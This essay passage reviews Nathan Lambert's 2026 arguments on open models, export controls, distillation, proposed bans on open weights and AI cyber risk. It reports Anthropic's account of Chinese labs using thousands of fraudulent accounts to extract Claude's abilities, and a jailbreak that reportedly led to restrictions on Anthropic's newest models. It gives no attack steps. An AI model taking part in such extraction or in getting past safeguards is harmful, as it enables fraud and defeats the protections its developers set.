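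That makes the goal affordable, but it is in some tension with his warning that academics need models similar to those at the frontier. How far a model can lag behind the frontier and still be useful depends on the research. A study of how training text shapes a model's knowledge can use an older model, but a study of new abilities may need a newer one.

The main constraint may be talent rather than money. In his essay on Huang, Lambert agreed with Dylan Patel, head of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who said, "It's not money, it's talent". Patel argued that the most talented people worked mainly at a few large companies, with the rest scattered across a hundred start-ups. If Patel is right, a grant for GPUs would achieve less than its size suggests, and the Action Plan's omission of immigration would matter more.

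A sceptic could also ask why taxpayers should pay for models that companies see little value in releasing. Lambert wrote in March 2026 that "very few businesses have a real monetary reason to build open models". The sceptic could add that Chinese companies already give good models away. A reader commenting on Lambert's post on the Action Plan objected that money spent on AI is not available for other sciences.

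Fully open models may deserve public funding even if their commercial value is low, because a developer that publishes its data and methods creates knowledge that competitors can use for free. Governments fund basic research for the same reason. Free Chinese models are an uncertain substitute, since Lambert doubted in April that the start-ups behind several of them could keep funding the rising cost of training. But shared knowledge is a much better reason to subsidise fully open models than to subsidise weights alone, which Meta and Amazon now release at their own expense.

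## What does he say about export controls, distillation and bans on open models?

Lambert wants American open models to replace Chinese ones, but he doesn't want the US government to restrict the competition to achieve this. Export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese developers can buy. Rules against distillation would stop them from training on the outputs of American models. A ban would apply to powerful models themselves, including the open-weight models that Americans download from China. Lambert thinks limiting chip sales would have a far greater effect than a crackdown on distillation, and he opposes any general ban on open models.

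### Chip controls after DeepSeek

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. Within a week, DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, as the think tank CSIS recounts in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. The final training run for V3 had cost only about $5 million, and some commentators concluded that US chip controls did not work.

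In *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, Lambert warned readers not to treat the price of one training run as the cost of a frontier model. Ai2 has estimated that exploratory work can take 82% of a training effort. If V3's final run was the other 18%, the computing alone for the whole effort would have cost about $28 million.

V3 was still cheap to train. It uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the standard estimate is

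6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, which V3 outperformed. But it is little evidence of whether the controls work, because they had hardly begun to have an effect. *DeepSeek what the headlines miss*, in the newsletter ChinaTalk, explained that DeepSeek had trained on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed to get past the first controls of October 2022. For DeepSeek's purposes, the H800 performed much like the H100 sold in America. In ChinaTalk's view, real restrictions started only in October 2023.

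By February 2026, Lambert was describing Chinese laboratories as short of chips rather than money. He wrote in the Interconnects post *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that restricting GPU sales would be "far more impactful" than restricting distillation, because smuggling tens of thousands of GPUs is much harder than getting access to a model. He added that developers who can't buy enough chips can pay for another company's model to generate training data, in effect using that company's chips. On this account, chip controls are one reason Chinese laboratories distil as much as they do.

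Lambert's February comparison with smuggling does not account for renting. A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may be able to use one over the internet in a data centre abroad, which a limit on shipments does not prevent. If so, sales restrictions have less effect than the comparison implies. Lambert and Florian Brand, his co-author on *The ATOM Report*, discussed this "remote access loophole" on 2 December in the podcast *Amazon's Ergo Open Model, US-China Gap Check-In, Escalating Geopolitics* (2026), just after ChinaTalk published an article titled "The Remote Access Rule Will Slow China's AI".

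In *The distillation panic*, a May 2026 Interconnects post, Lambert also relayed Kevin Xu's argument against cutting China off. Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, thinks Chinese companies that rely on distillation may never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead, so ending it could make them stronger in the long run. Lambert noted that people have the same debate about advanced semiconductors. He said he understood the trade-offs but did not settle them.

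### What distillation adds to Chinese models

In its original technical sense, distillation means training a "student" model to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to each possible next token. Outsiders cannot do this with a closed model, because its API (the interface customers' software uses to send it requests) does not reveal enough about those probabilities. People now use the term for a simpler process, in which a developer sends the teacher many prompts, collects and filters the answers, and trains its own model to predict them. The teacher can also grade the student's work or clean up existing data.

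Lambert calls the result synthetic data, and says using it is arguably the most common way researchers improve models day to day. The process often has several stages. A team might use GPT to produce examples, train a small model on them to convert PDFs into clean text, and then train a new language model on that text. He asks whether the new model is "distilled from GPT", a question with no obvious answer.

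In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of "industrial-scale campaigns" to extract Claude's abilities. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms and regional restrictions. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, aimed at coding and using software tools. Moonshot had over 3.4 million, which also covered computer vision and data analysis, and DeepSeek had just over 150,000. In its post, which Interconnects quotes at length, Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" but complains that competitors can use it to acquire abilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them.

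Lambert estimated how useful these exchanges were. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. The supervised fine-tuning data for Ai2's Olmo 3 was 20 billion tokens, and he thought a tenfold increase would be very reasonable. He concluded that the data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. On the same assumption, DeepSeek would have collected at most 3.75 billion tokens, which he expected to have a negligible effect.

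He gave two reasons not to draw strong conclusions from the totals. First, adding a teacher's answers to a training pipeline is itself a research problem, and researchers have often found that a particular teacher makes the student worse. Second, the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, where most of the computing goes into generating the model's own attempts, which another model cannot supply. He therefore doubted that distillation was crucial to the Chinese laboratories' post-training, or that anyone could easily measure its effect in months.

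*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly describes outputs from frontier models as a fantastic starting point for teaching a model to reason, but far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Xu adds, in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, that independent labs rely on distillation more because they are desperate for good data, while labs inside large technology groups can draw on their sister companies' users. A crackdown would therefore hurt Moonshot more than Alibaba. Chinese developers may also need Claude and GPT less over time. In a later piece, *How distillation is used today*, Lambert pointed out that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to act as teachers.

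All this is informed judgement rather than measurement. Anthropic could count only the accounts it detected, and Lambert noted that nobody knows how much the same labs distilled from other American models.

### Why he calls the campaign regulatory capture

By May a bill on distillation had advanced out of a congressional committee, an executive order called for action, and members of Congress were questioning American companies that build on Chinese models. Lambert's response in *The distillation panic* was mostly about terminology. He agreed that some Chinese laboratories were abusing APIs to get data that developers meant to keep hidden, and that stopping them mattered for the American lead. But he wanted people to call this jailbreaking or abuse, because he thought the term "distillation attack" would give a bad name to a technique that nearly everyone uses. Nvidia's Nemotron models were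 trained largely using Chinese open-weight models, and Ai2's Olmo using a mixture of open and closed ones. Elon Musk said in court that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's technology.

He did not expect Congress to ban open models outright, but he feared a law that would leave companies unsure whether they could safely use a model whose developer had abused an API. He thought Chinese developers would carry on regardless, while American academics and small companies would lose the models they build on. He estimated that producing and establishing replacements would take six months or more.

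Lambert (2026) went further in July in *6 months to live for open models*, calling the distillation debate "largely a regulatory capture campaign" led by Anthropic, which would gain a great deal commercially if Washington banned the Chinese developers it had accused. He also argued that if copying Claude is as dangerous as Anthropic suggests, the company ought to be able to secure its own API and should explain why it cannot.

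Anthropic does have a commercial interest, but that does not make its complaint false, and Lambert himself called its concern "very fair" in February. His claim that Anthropic is "effectively" asking for a ban on almost all Chinese open-weight models is an inference about where its recommendations lead. In the passages he quoted in February, Anthropic objects to fraud and defends ordinary distillation. The demand that Anthropic secure its API is also hard to reconcile with his February essay, where he wrote that fully restricting distillation through scattered accounts "seems almost impossible". If so, Anthropic may be unable to stop the copying even if it is right about the danger.

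He preferred to leave enforcement to the companies. Anthropic addressed the subject in an October 2026 post, "Distillation defenses", and OpenAI followed in November with "Combatting adversarial distillation".

### The June order and the withdrawal of Fable 5

In June 2026 the debate moved from training methods to access to the models. Trump's order that month had left early government access to new models voluntary. But on 12 June the administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national, or any user abroad, access to its newest models.

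Anthropic had just released two versions, Mythos 5 for vetted organisations and Fable 5, with extra safeguards, for everyone else. Anthropic then shut off both. Techdirt reported that the trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had alerted the government.

Two days later, in *Welcome to the AGI era of AI governance*, Lambert (2026) criticised both sides. He thought the jailbreak raised a legitimate but very narrow security concern, which did not justify the government's action because no model is perfectly immune to jailbreaks. He called the action heavy-handed and politically coloured. He also considered it self-defeating, because the American AI industry cannot function if foreign nationals in the country are barred from building with its best models. He expected officials with little technical expertise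 to start judging releases "on vibes".

Lambert wrote that Anthropic was partly to blame for its situation. He guessed that this kind of intervention would have come 6 to 12 months later without years of comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons. He also thought Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had taken too long to answer the government's call. He told open-source advocates who were celebrating Anthropic's trouble that similar action against an open model was very likely in three months to two years.

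He called a ban on exporting any model weights, open or closed, a lasting mistake for the United States, but considered a ban on importing open weights more likely. Anthropic could obey the June directive by switching off a service that it ran. Downloaded weights can't be switched off remotely, so to enforce an import ban the government would have to pursue the firms that host the model or build on it.

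The following week Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, made the case to a general audience, after several media outlets had turned the article down. They argued that open source had served education, innovation and competition for decades, and that AI changed none of this. Much of their evidence concerns software such as Linux and applies poorly to model weights. They argued more convincingly that many American start-ups used Chinese open models because they could not afford closed ones, and that if Washington restricted open models, other countries would adopt China's.

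### "6 months to live for open models"

On 12 July Lambert shortened his forecast. He thought the most likely move was to ban or indefinitely delay any open-weight model meaningfully more capable than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was already open-weight. Given the usual gap between open and closed models, he expected the next open models to exceed that level within six months.

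According to the reports Lambert relied on, the White House was discussing an order that would probably cover only Chinese models and government use. He thought wider limits would follow once an open model matched Anthropic's Mythos and the new government review flagged it. He also expected any threshold to rise more slowly for open models than for closed ones, partly because closed models are easier to secure and partly because their makers lobby better.

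His main objection to banning open models was that one country's ban cannot stop the files from circulating. If a model stays legal in China, a criminal can still get it, and the American ban stops only people who obey the law. Open development would continue elsewhere, with less American influence over it. He thought only a global agreement could limit open models, and that the world was far from reaching one.

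This argument is persuasive about downloading models but less so about using them. In April, Lambert argued in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that a leaked Mythos would not arm every teenager, because he estimated that running a model of its size would take around 100 high-end GPUs and cost about $10,000 a day. If he is right, most would-be attackers could not afford to run the model themselves and would have to use a hosting company, which a government can regulate. Such rules would not stop a well-funded group or a foreign state, but they could reduce casual misuse, and Lambert's July essay does not consider them.

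In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, the cybersecurity writer Tom Uren (2026) doubted that restricting access could do much by then. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had issued a warning that urged organisations to prepare. Uren read the warning as an admission that governments could no longer keep AI's offensive abilities in safe hands, and he agreed, because freely available models had caught up.

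Lambert proposed two ways out. The first was for an American company to release an open model of similar strength, so that the debate would no longer be about China alone. He named Microsoft, Meta and Reflection, though he had less faith in Meta under its new leadership. The second was for everyone outside the frontier laboratories to form a coalition and lobby. The open letter that Nvidia's Jensen Huang shared that month was a start. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* agreed with much of the letter but pointed out Nvidia's commercial interest in it, which Lambert also acknowledges. He accuses Anthropic of lobbying for its own profit, so he has to allow the same charge against his allies.

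Stronger open models did arrive. Lambert's Harvard timeline lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in August. In October Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to release its weights by 4 November. The model scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index. The scores surprised Lambert, but he found users' impressions mixed.

The American models Lambert had asked for were also released, and he ranked Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, above GLM-5.3. No general ban was in force almost five months after his forecast, since an American company could still publish weights for a model beyond the threshold he set in July. A limit on government use of Chinese models, the measure he had first heard about, would not have stopped these releases. The six months covered by his forecast end in January 2027.

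### Was he wrong about cyber risk?

Lambert's case against a ban depends on how much harm a powerful open model would do, and he has been less sure about cybersecurity than about most things. In his April essay on Mythos, he recalled that people had also feared GPT-2 and GPT-4, but he admitted that attacks on real computer systems were a far more tangible danger. He conceded that cyber abuse might be a "red line" beyond which releasing weights becomes "morally grey". He was reassured that open models usually take 6 to 18 months to match a closed lab's new abilities.

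By the autumn he was more confident. He judged that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level, and more than a month after GLM-5.3's release he saw little public sign of harm. He wrote that an open-weight Mythos in April would have been "more or less fine". He expected more incidents, but thought risk would accelerate rather than jump suddenly.

Several critical flaws in widely used software were then disclosed, in what people called "Black October". The most serious was in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Brand and Lambert asked on their 25 October podcast whether they had been wrong, and Lambert answered in writing five days later.

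In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) conceded that he should have defined "fine" and was no longer sure the word suited an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had soberly predicted a new era of instability. He also said that he was not a cybersecurity expert and was nervous about his position.

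He still kept most of his position. He thought some warnings were exaggerated, such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin's remark that Mythos in criminal hands "would be an actual disaster". He noted that the damage had so far fallen on companies running large digital products, not on public infrastructure. The research group Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to find a serious flaw in the Firefox browser, but he stressed that finding a flaw is only one step towards causing harm. He also maintained that open models help to balance attack and defence.

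The October disclosures are weaker evidence against open weights than they appear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *The Hackening*, reports that researchers found the PHP flaw with GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, and had planned to release the fix before announcing it. A month later, the research firm SemiAnalysis listed many more incidents in *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026), including a $6.34 billion loss at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and breaches at several software companies. But the list also includes a halt to US flights caused by a router upgrade, and it does not separate incidents involving open models from those involving closed ones.

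GLM-5.3 is also a poor test of his claim about April. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April and gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software. Defenders therefore had about four months to work before Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, attackers would have had the model immediately. A September without serious attacks may show that the head start helped, which is a reason to delay the release of the most capable weights, but it cannot show that the world would have been fine without the delay. Lambert was right to ask in April how much people could clean up with months of private access to Mythos.
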